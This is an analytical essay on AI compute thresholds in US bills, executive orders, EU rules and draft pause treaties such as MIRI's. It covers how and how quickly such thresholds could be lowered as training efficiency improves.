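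The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. With tiers, a model that falls below an outdated threshold may still be covered by a lower one. Suppose, for example, that light duties start at 10^24 operations and strict ones at 10^26, and that efficiency triples each year. After three years, a developer could use 3.7 × 10^24 operations to reach the capability that originally took 10^26. The model would avoid the strict duties but still be subject to the light ones. After a little over four years, a model of that capability would avoid both. If the light duties include reporting, the regulator would learn about such models before they fall outside the law, and would have evidence for lowering the upper threshold.

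Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework in April 2024 for preventing AI from contributing to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It gave 10^26 operations as an initial compute threshold, which implies that they expected someone to change it. A model also had to be general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering or cybersecurity, so lowering the threshold would not have brought in every model above it. The senators introduced a bill that December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

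### A new definition that needs a new law

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would create a Department of Energy testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

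The Energy Secretary "may, by a rule, propose a new definition" of a covered system at any time. The new definition could lower the threshold, raise it or replace compute with something else, but it would not take effect until a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

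Legally, then, the Secretary would only have a power to recommend. This is weaker than the European Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, because the Secretary's rule would have no effect unless Congress acted. The bill neither requires Congress to vote on the proposal nor sets a deadline for a vote. It also does not require the Secretary to propose anything, whereas California's Department of Technology must send recommendations every year.

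Given the duties attached to the threshold, it is reasonable for legislators to require a vote before it is lowered. The bill has no cost floor, revenue test or exemption for small developers. It counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, and it covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered system. If the Secretary could lower the threshold to 10^25 without a vote, many more developers would face the ban on release and the daily fines, including some with small budgets. Legislators could also have let the Secretary lower the threshold for reporting or testing without a vote, and required one only for the ban.

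The bill mentions algorithmic efficiency elsewhere, in its requirements for a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan would have to include, among other things, "adaptive governance strategies that account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", and the Secretary would have to update it at least once a year. This yearly duty applies to the plan, not the threshold, so a Secretary could meet it by recommending a lower threshold each year while the program continued to test only systems above 10^26.

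That could matter over the program's life, which the bill limits to seven years unless Congress renews it. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that tracked a fixed capability would fall by a factor of almost 2,200 in that time, from 10^26 to about 4.6 × 10^22. Developers would have to submit systems for testing only if they exceeded 10^26, so testing would provide little evidence about the efficient models below the threshold, which would make the case for lowering it harder to establish. The plan must also outline ways to monitor hardware and cloud computing, based on how compute relates to the performance of the systems tested. That relationship could show that newer models achieve more with each operation, though it would not reveal a particular model below the threshold.

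### Federal action in 2026

Two later bills could put a federal threshold into law. One is Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, a U.S. Senate bill that also covers children's online safety and AI companions. The section headings in its title on a "risk-based framework for AI systems" closely follow those of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, including an obligation to participate and an advanced AI evaluation program. If the draft also keeps that bill's definition, the Secretary would again need a new law to change the threshold.

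In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte has put forward the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (July 22, 2026), which would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. How such a law defines the frontier could affect states even where their own laws survive. California's SB 53 ties the advice of the state's Department of Technology to federal definitions, so a federal threshold that officials could not easily change might also keep California's from changing.

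Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight but does not require formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. An outdated boundary for the category does less direct harm under a voluntary scheme, because the government can invite the developer of an efficient model to take part and any developer can decline. The boundary would matter much more if Congress or a later order made participation compulsory.

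### Whether any of these clauses requires a reduction

The table compares the federal clauses that set out a procedure for changing the threshold.

| Instrument | Who could change the threshold | How often | Direction | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials | "As needed on a regular basis" | Either | None |
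| Executive Order 14110, cloud customers | Commerce Secretary | "As necessary and appropriate" | Either | None |
| 2025 export rule | Nobody: it rose with published models | Whenever a larger leading model was published | Up only, unless BIS amended the rule | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary proposes | No schedule | Either | Must enact a resolution of approval |

All four orders and bills start with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and none expressly requires officials to lower it. Executive Order 14110 came closest. If Commerce had found that developers could train models meeting the order's definition with 10^25 operations, it would have been difficult to argue that no update was "needed". But Commerce would have had to make that finding itself, and a president who disagreed could have revoked the duty to update the threshold.

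Federal drafters wrote a self-adjusting threshold into the export rule, but they designed it to rise. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would need to use a fixed reference model, as SB 1047's early performance test did, instead of the latest published model.

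## What do pause proposals and draft treaties say about falling thresholds?

Proposals to pause AI development are more explicit than existing laws about which way a compute threshold should move, and most of their drafters expect it to fall. Their thresholds usually trigger bans instead of reporting duties. No government has adopted any of them. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt superintelligence development. The draft would let an official lower the limits immediately. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because a limit that kept falling would eventually reach ordinary computers.

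### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the plainest early demand for a falling threshold. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs. He also proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

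Yudkowsky stated the fixed-capability aim in one sentence, but he did not specify a starting threshold, how fast to lower it or who would lower it. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted states to track every graphics chip sold because developers train AI models on these chips.

The ceiling would have to keep falling for as long as the ban lasted. Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. If efficiency tripled every year, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would need to drop to about 1.7 × 10^19 within ten years. One NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform that many operations in under five hours at its rated speed. A ban meant to last decades therefore also needs a way to slow efficiency gains.

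### A treaty with a yearly review

Later in 2023, the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" with two thresholds. States would ban AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 operations. Developers of systems between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 operations and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

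The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. The treaty expressly recognises that dangerous systems will need less computing power over time because of better algorithms and other improvements, such as new prompting methods. None of the laws discussed so far states this expectation as clearly.

The draft provides for a periodic review, but the parties could accept that dangerous systems need less compute and still leave the threshold at 10^24. The draft has no voting rule for changing the number and no default if the parties disagree. It would leave adjustments of both thresholds to an international agency, which the parties would only promise to negotiate. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

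A yearly meeting may also be too slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, notes that Heim and Koessler favoured revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold needed for a fixed capability falls by two-thirds between yearly meetings but by only about a sixth in two months.

Lowering the threshold would make some existing models illegal, because the draft bans the possession and use of systems above it as well as their development. If the parties cut the Moratorium Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 operations, a company could no longer legally keep a model it had already trained with 5 × 10^23. That model would probably be less capable than the newer, more efficient models that the parties wanted to stop. Banning only new training runs would avoid this problem.

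The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers commonly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and the definition, read literally, would exclude all of those operations. Drafters could easily correct this, but if left uncorrected, it would create a much bigger gap than an outdated threshold would.

### Up by schedule, down by vote

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed two compute thresholds that would rise and fall. Above the "Frontier" threshold, inspectors would oversee each training run and could pause it. Runs above the higher "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that ending a pause would not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. When a discovery made training more efficient, a neutral international board of experts would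 lower them by a very rapid but formal vote.

Suppose the Horizon threshold starts at 10^25 and rises by 0.1% a day. After a year it would reach 1.44 × 10^25. If someone discovered a method that tripled efficiency and the board cut the threshold to a third, the threshold would end the year at 4.8 × 10^24 instead. A developer using the new method could then reach at most the capability that the original schedule would have allowed.

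This works well for a single large discovery, but much of the progress in algorithms comes from small improvements that might not prompt a vote individually. If small improvements tripled efficiency over the year and the board did nothing, the permitted effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.3 instead of 1.44. The default is also riskier than in most of the laws, because the threshold rises when officials fail to act. But developers would know well in advance when larger runs would become legal.

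Dalrymple's counting method would remove the advantage of distillation. It adds up all the computation in a model's history since September 2021, including the training of any base model and of any model that generated some of the training data. The student model in the earlier SB 53 example, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, would count as more than 2 × 10^26 because the total would include its teacher's compute.

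A strict count of this kind could become unmanageable, since text from the internet may contain the outputs of many AI models. Dalrymple therefore proposed a safe harbour under which developers who trained a new model only on data that provably existed before September 2021 would not have to trace the data's origins any further. He also weighted operations by number format, so an 8-bit multiplication would count as one operation and a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2.

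### Other starting numbers and other tests

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set widely different compute thresholds for regulation. Miotti and Wasil chose 10^21 operations, the researcher Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. If efficiency triples each year, the ten-thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest thresholds equals more than eight years of progress. For the first few years, the starting threshold could matter more than the clause for updating it.

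Bilge's treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 operations, and would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

PauseAI adds a test based on capabilities rather than compute. It covers models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Like the performance test in the early versions of SB 1047, this ties coverage to a fixed reference model. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the test might be hard to enforce.

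In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti, Bilge and others prefer compute to parameter count because authorities can monitor compute more easily. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues also see promise in measuring the amount and quality of training data. Measuring data quality could capture some efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but Heim and Koessler found no objective or standardised way to do this.

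Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Crossing its compute threshold would trigger audits by an international network of AI safety institutes, covering the model and the developer's security and governance. The network could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable.

The proposals give less detail on how officials should calculate a new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to compare models on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could adjust the threshold. For instance, if the previous best model took 10^24 operations to reach a score and a new one took 4 × 10^23, the panel might cut the threshold by 60%.

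They reject capability tests as the trigger for the pause itself, because tests cannot reveal every unknown danger. Calibrating a threshold is easier because the panel only has to compare models on abilities it can already measure. They still want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

An effective ban would make this calibration harder. The only new models the panel could test would be those trained below the ceiling, so it would have to assume that the same gains applied at the ceiling. If efficiency gains grow with the size of the run, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, the panel would underestimate the gains at the ceiling and lower the threshold too little.

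### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. Their draft sets three limits.

| Limit | Operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Developers must report the run in advance and obtain written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | States ban further training of an existing model |
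| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | States ban the training run |

The ban applies to training, so people could keep using models that already exist. The draft also limits post-training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. States cannot recall a model that anyone can download, but they can try to stop people from improving it substantially. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

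The strict limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is below the compute used for some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI estimated that a training run at the strict limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not consider the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it recommended a limit well below their compute because nobody knows how much superintelligence would take.

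### How the limits would change

A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the limits through its Director-General. An Executive Council would sit above it, initially consisting of the United States and China, and either country could veto a change.

The Director-General could also change the limits immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". An urgent change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft doesn't restrict this power to reductions, but the condition fits them much better than increases, because leaving a limit low for another month seems unlikely to endanger security.

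The Council acts by consensus, which Scher and colleagues say protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. Requiring consensus also makes it harder to lower a limit that has become too high. If the Director-General cut the strict limit from 10^24 to 10^23 after a breakthrough, either country could restore 10^24 a month later by withholding its approval.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide on a change by majority vote if the members did not reach consensus within 24 hours. A single country could not then undo a reduction, but the United States or China might be less willing to join an agreement in which other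 countries could outvote it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, keeps the two-country Council and the thirty-day power.

The Technical Body would have better evidence for lowering thresholds than most of the officials discussed so far. For every run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to give it their code and supervised access to their data, and it could request copies of the model during training. It could also test finished models to decide whether the limits needed revision. If a run of 10^23 operations produced a model that would have taken 3 × 10^23 a year earlier, the Technical Body could detect the change. The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would examine only systems above the bill's main threshold.

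### Defences other than a lower number

The starting limit is low partly to leave room for progress before and after the agreement takes effect. How long that room would last depends on the rate of progress, and Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They take this rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). That paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed over 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

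Newer data suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar capability and selects those that took less compute than any before them. The compute required fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. These estimates are based on few models, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI also acknowledged in its post that the recent trend appeared to be much faster than threefold.

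Training DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b took three to five times as much compute as the strict limit allows. Efficiency gains would erase that margin in 12 to 18 months at a threefold yearly rate, or in six to eight months at a tenfold rate. At the faster rate, a margin measured in November 2025 would be gone by the summer of 2026. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication, so negotiators who wanted to keep the original margin would probably have to start with a lower limit.

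Once the agreement was in force, training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques that the Technical Body had whitelisted. The capability legally available from 10^24 operations should therefore stay roughly constant, even if developers kept discovering better methods. The version on the book's website has no whitelist.

The whitelist does not apply below 10^22 operations, where developers need no approval. MIRI describes each threshold as a gamble. The first is that 10^24 operations are too few to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that 10^22 operations remain too few even with methods developed illegally afterwards. The second threshold is a hundred times lower, which equals about four years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or two years if it improves tenfold each year.

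The draft therefore restricts research too. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for it. With steady algorithmic progress, states would have to monitor ever smaller chip clusters, until even consumer computers became dangerous. A sudden advance could have the same effect with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. And an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

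The wording of the ban does not fully match the first reason. It covers improvements that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for dangerous systems or significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models. Twelve successive improvements of 10% each would triple efficiency without any one of them being dramatic. The earlier text on the book's website covers any improvement to the efficiency of frontier methods, which would include small improvements but restrict far more ordinary research. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body could widen the definition later, again subject to a veto.

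### The limit set by unmonitored chips

States can enforce a compute limit only if they can find the machines that could be used to break it. MIRI's draft would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen of them at full speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 per second, so 10^24 operations would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 730 days. Scher and colleagues reach the same result by assuming, more realistically, that the developer uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast, and that the chips achieve half their rated speed. The next table applies the calculation to lower limits.

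| Limit (operations) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 117 days |
| 10^21 | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 10^20 | 1.8 hours | 28 hours |

A developer with an undeclared cluster just below the permitted size would need two years to exceed the original strict limit. MIRI thinks a run that long would be unprecedented and that somebody might detect it. If the Council lowered the strict limit to 10^22, the same cluster could exceed it in about a week. The Council would then have to reduce the permitted cluster size as well, which the Director-General's thirty-day power also covers.

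Keeping the limit at 10^24 would not solve the problem, because the capability it was meant to prevent would need less compute. If efficiency kept improving despite the ban on research, an unmonitored cluster could reach that capability in less time each year.

| Years after the start | 16 H100s, threefold yearly gain | Chips needed to do it in 730 days | 16 H100s, tenfold yearly gain | Chips needed to do it in 730 days |
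|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 16 | 730 days | 16 |
| 1 | 243 days | 5.3 | 73 days | 1.6 |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 | 7.3 days | 0.16 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 | 18 hours | 0.016 |

To keep a two-year delay, states would have to monitor individual H100s within three years at the slower rate and within two years at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

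Small clusters would be hard to detect even before any threshold is lowered. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI conceded in a later post that states probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 117 days, and one of 1,000 could do so in under 12. The two-year figure therefore applies only if owners obey the limit on cluster size. Otherwise, the delay depends on how large a cluster they can hide.

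The draft's rules are meant to stop people from combining small clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, work together over a network or have very fast connections, and the draft limits their total memory. Its research ban also covers methods for training across scattered machines. Without these rules, someone with ten permitted clusters could in principle cut the two years to 73 days.

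### Would a cap slow the efficiency gains?

Researchers also need compute to discover better training methods, so a cap might slow the progress that makes it outdated. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, examined whether caps would have prevented past discoveries. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* is among the proposals that rely on training thresholds.

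He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models. For each, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under different compute caps. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A cap of eight H100 chips gave a similar result.

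Some important discoveries took little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 operations, which 16 H100s at full speed could repeat in about 42 minutes. FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the Transformer's main calculations, took 6.2 × 10^20, or about 11 hours on the same chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, though some of these required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware roughly as fast as 50 H100s.

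Barnett concludes that caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Most of these experiments would fit below MIRI's Monitored Threshold, which applies to each training run separately, so a researcher could do a hundred runs of 10^20 operations without reporting any. The study therefore supports adding legal restrictions on research if the aim is to stop efficiency from improving.

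Its count could be too high or too low. Published papers often leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real compute used was higher than reported. The catalogue also omits the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all innovations in post-training. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and might look for methods suited to small machines, so more innovations might survive than it counted.

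Compute caps may have more effect in the future. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the medians for such innovations in 2028 will be 10^24 operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. MIRI's limits would block or expose many experiments of that size.

Other studies disagree about how much progress depends on large-scale compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured gain came from larger training runs rather than a steady flow of new ideas. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold each year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes a large share of the gains to methods that also work at small scale, including FlashAttention, and concludes that progress could continue under hardware limits.

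These findings are compatible because the Transformer took little compute to discover, but its advantage grew with scale. A cap would have limited the benefit but not prevented the discovery. Under an effective cap, efficiency would probably keep improving, but more slowly than in the past. Officials who lowered a threshold at the historical rate of efficiency gains might cut it further than necessary. This is a reason to measure progress in monitored runs instead of fixing a schedule in advance.

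### Objections and the drafters' replies

A reader of MIRI's post objected that 10^24 operations was so far below the thresholds in existing laws that policymakers might dismiss it. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis. A co-author replied that the post's main purpose was to provide such an analysis, and hoped that current regulators would use it too. The objection is also weakened by the fact that a ban meant to prevent human extinction needs a much wider margin than a reporting law, where missing some models below the threshold is more acceptable.

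Another reader thought that 10^20 operations, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day, might be enough to build superintelligence. Since states could not realistically enforce such a low limit, the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing it. MIRI's draft addresses this only partly. It is meant to stop people from discovering methods that efficient, but if the knowledge already existed or leaked, neither a lower threshold nor chip inspections would contain it. Scher and colleagues accept that a change of this kind could defeat their agreement.

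Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is clearer, as many governments would prefer. They say that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that states need to stop before anyone trains a system that has it. Afterwards, states would have to control the model's use as well as new training. Delay also lets more chips spread, they add, which makes later limits harder to enforce. Falling compute requirements strengthen their argument, because a violator needs fewer chips with each year of delay.

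Monitoring chips and researchers could also give governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They suggest safeguards such as narrowly defined powers and control by several countries. The risk would grow if the limits kept falling, because inspectors would have to move from large data centres to small businesses and eventually to people's homes. The drafters partly share this concern, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

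A low limit would also block some useful models. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one critic feared that a long pause would delay medical advances and lead to many deaths. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use and lets the Technical Body exempt safe activities, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 operations. Yudkowsky had considered a narrower exception for AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated the ban. Exemptions reduce the number of useful models a low threshold blocks, but inspectors then have to distinguish exempt large training runs from prohibited ones.

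Developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it do more computation when it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict. Scher and colleagues recognise that a shift towards this method could weaken their agreement, but think the agreement would probably still work if states adopted it soon. The Technical Body could lower the training limits to compensate, but that would not affect existing models.

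## How quickly could each procedure lower a threshold, and who could block it?

The draft agreement from MIRI could lower a compute threshold within days, but either the United States or China could undo the change a month later. The European Commission would probably need seven to 15 months, and SB 1047's yearly regulation would have taken about eight to 11 months. SB 53's threshold can change only through a new law, which would take about 11 months if California's legislators acted at once and 23 months if they waited for the next official report. These figures are estimates, because no official has yet used any of the four procedures.

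### One discovery, four procedures

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, researchers publish a training method that reaches any given capability with a tenth of the compute. To keep covering the same capability, officials everywhere try to divide their thresholds by ten. The EU's would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, California's from 10^26 to 10^25, and the draft agreement's strict limit from 10^24 to 10^23.

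The European Commission would start by drafting a delegated act, for which it has no deadline. Two to six months seems a reasonable estimate for changing one number, but judging by the Commission's record, it could take longer. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, but it does not appear to have published a draft since.

The public then has four weeks to comment, except in emergencies and some other cases, according to the European Commission's *Implementing acts*. The Commission must also consult national experts. When it revised the rules for auctioning carbon allowances, the Commission published its draft on December 8, 2025, and discussed the comments with its expert group 45 days later.

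Parliament and the Council then have three to six months to object. The usual limit for delegated acts is two months, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*. If both institutions quickly agreed not to object, the new threshold could apply about five months after the discovery. The AI Act has no urgency procedure, unlike some other EU laws. Article 28 of one of those laws, reproduced in *Chapter VI General Provisions*, lets an urgent delegated act take effect immediately and apply until Parliament or the Council objects.

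Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members, not just those voting, and the Council of the European Union can block it by a qualified majority. A qualified majority requires at least 55% of member states, so France and Germany, which wanted a higher threshold in 2025, could not block a lower one alone. They could more easily persuade the Commission not to propose it.

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must send its first report by January 1, 2027, a month too early to cover the discovery, and its second a year later. Legislators who waited for the second report would introduce a bill in early 2028. In 2026, also an election year, both houses had until August 31 to pass bills and the governor had until September 30 to sign most of them, according to the California State Assembly calendar. If the 2028 deadlines were similar, the new threshold would take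 effect on January 1, 2029.

Legislators could also act without a report. The last day to introduce bills in 2025 was February 21, according to the California State Senate (2024), and a similar deadline in 2027 would leave about three weeks to introduce a bill. After that, they could still add the new threshold to an existing bill, perhaps one enacting the shutdown powers and safety standards that the state proposed in November 2026. The California Budget & Policy Center notes that the deadline for passing bills in odd-numbered years is typically in September, so the change could apply from January 1, 2028. California's constitution also allows urgency laws, which take effect as soon as the governor signs them but need a two-thirds vote in each house.

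SB 1047's agency would have had until January 1, 2028, to issue its second yearly regulation. It could have acted sooner, because the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required regulations "on or before" that date. California agencies generally follow a fixed sequence when they make regulations:

1. The agency publishes a notice, which opens a 45-day comment period, as the Speech-Language Pathology and Audiology and Hearing Aid Dispensers Board's *Regulatory Process* describes.
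2. It answers the comments. Under SB 1047, the Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve the regulation.
3. The state's Office of Administrative Law has 30 working days to approve or reject it, according to CDII's *The Rulemaking Process* (2024), a guide from a state data office.
4. The regulation takes effect on one of four dates a year, unless the agency shows good cause for an earlier one, as the California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Effective Dates of California Regulations* explains.

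If the agency had spent a month on drafting and another on comments and the board's approval, the legal review would have ended around the end of June, and the new threshold would have applied from October 1, 2027. An emergency regulation could have been much faster. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *How regulations are made* describes a legal review of ten calendar days for these regulations, which last 180 days and can be renewed. The agency would have had to show that an emergency existed and still get the board's approval. Even then, the bill's $100 million cost floor could have cancelled most or all of the reduction.

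Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General could cut the limits on the day of the discovery, but the cut would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China approved it. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same cut again. If so, the thirty-day limit would be a weak restraint. An objecting country could not dismiss the Director-General on its own, because the Executive Council makes such decisions by consensus.

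The draft would offer some protection even before the Director-General acted. The new method would not be on the list of approved techniques, so inspectors would have to refuse any run above 10^22 operations that used it. The Technical Body could also pause a whole class of training runs if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. But runs below 10^22 would be unmonitored, and with the new method such a run could achieve what used to take 10^23, so the most urgent step would be to cut the Monitored Threshold to 10^21.

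| Procedure | Main steps | Estimated time from February 1, 2027 | Who can block a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Drafting (2–6 months), comments and experts (about 1.5), adoption (0.5–1), objection period (3–6) | 7–15 months | The Commission, by not proposing it; Parliament; the Council |
| SB 53 | Next report (11 months), then a bill and its start date (12); or a bill in 2027 without waiting | 11–23 months | Either house of the Legislature; the governor, unless two-thirds of each house override the veto |
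| SB 1047, had it become law | Drafting (1 month or more), comments (1.5), replies and board approval (1 or more), legal review (1.5), wait for a start date | 8–11 months | The agency, by delaying; the Board of Frontier Models; the Office of Administrative Law |
| Draft agreement | Director-General's order, then approval by the Executive Council | Days, with approval due within 30 days | The Director-General, by not acting; the United States or China after 30 days |

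### What a delay costs

Training methods keep improving while officials work on a new threshold. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the new threshold takes L years to set, a model trained below the old threshold can by then reach a capability that would have taken g^L times as much compute at the start.

| Delay | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency improves tenfold each year |
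|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 |
| 15 months | 3.9 | 18 |
| 2 years | 9 | 100 |

In the invented case, this gradual drift adds to the tenfold jump. Suppose California took 23 months to lower its threshold and efficiency otherwise tripled each year. Just before the new law applied, a developer could use 10^26 operations to reach a capability that would have taken about 8 × 10^27 before the discovery. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 would correct only for the jump, so developers could still stay below it with models up to about eight times the original threshold, measured in effective compute.

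Yearly updates also leave a gap. If a new threshold takes effect P years after officials gathered their evidence and then stays in force for a year, the drift grows from g^P to g^(P+1) before the next update, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. For SB 53, P would be about one year even if the Legislature acted on every report, so the drift would grow from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9 if efficiency tripled each year. With an eight-month process, like the faster estimate for SB 1047, it would grow from about 2 to about 6. More frequent reports would help only if the bodies that act on them also moved faster.

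Officials could allow for the delay by choosing a lower number than current evidence supports. If the Commission expected its act to take 15 months and efficiency to triple each year, it would set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^23 instead of 10^24. If progress were slower, the threshold would cover weaker models than intended. Companies could also object that Article 51(3) requires thresholds to reflect the state of the art, which is hard to reconcile with basing them on a forecast.

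### How much power legislators can delegate

The simplest way to save time is to let one official change the threshold, but constitutions limit how much power legislators can delegate. The EU treaties, as quoted by the German think tank cep, reserve the "essential elements" of an area for legislation and require legislators to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of each delegation. In 2012 the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if they required political choices between conflicting interests.

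A cut to 10^24 would probably satisfy that test, since the legislators expressly let the Commission amend the figure. A cut to 10^23 would be riskier, because a company could argue that the Commission had abolished the distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models, which only the legislators may do.

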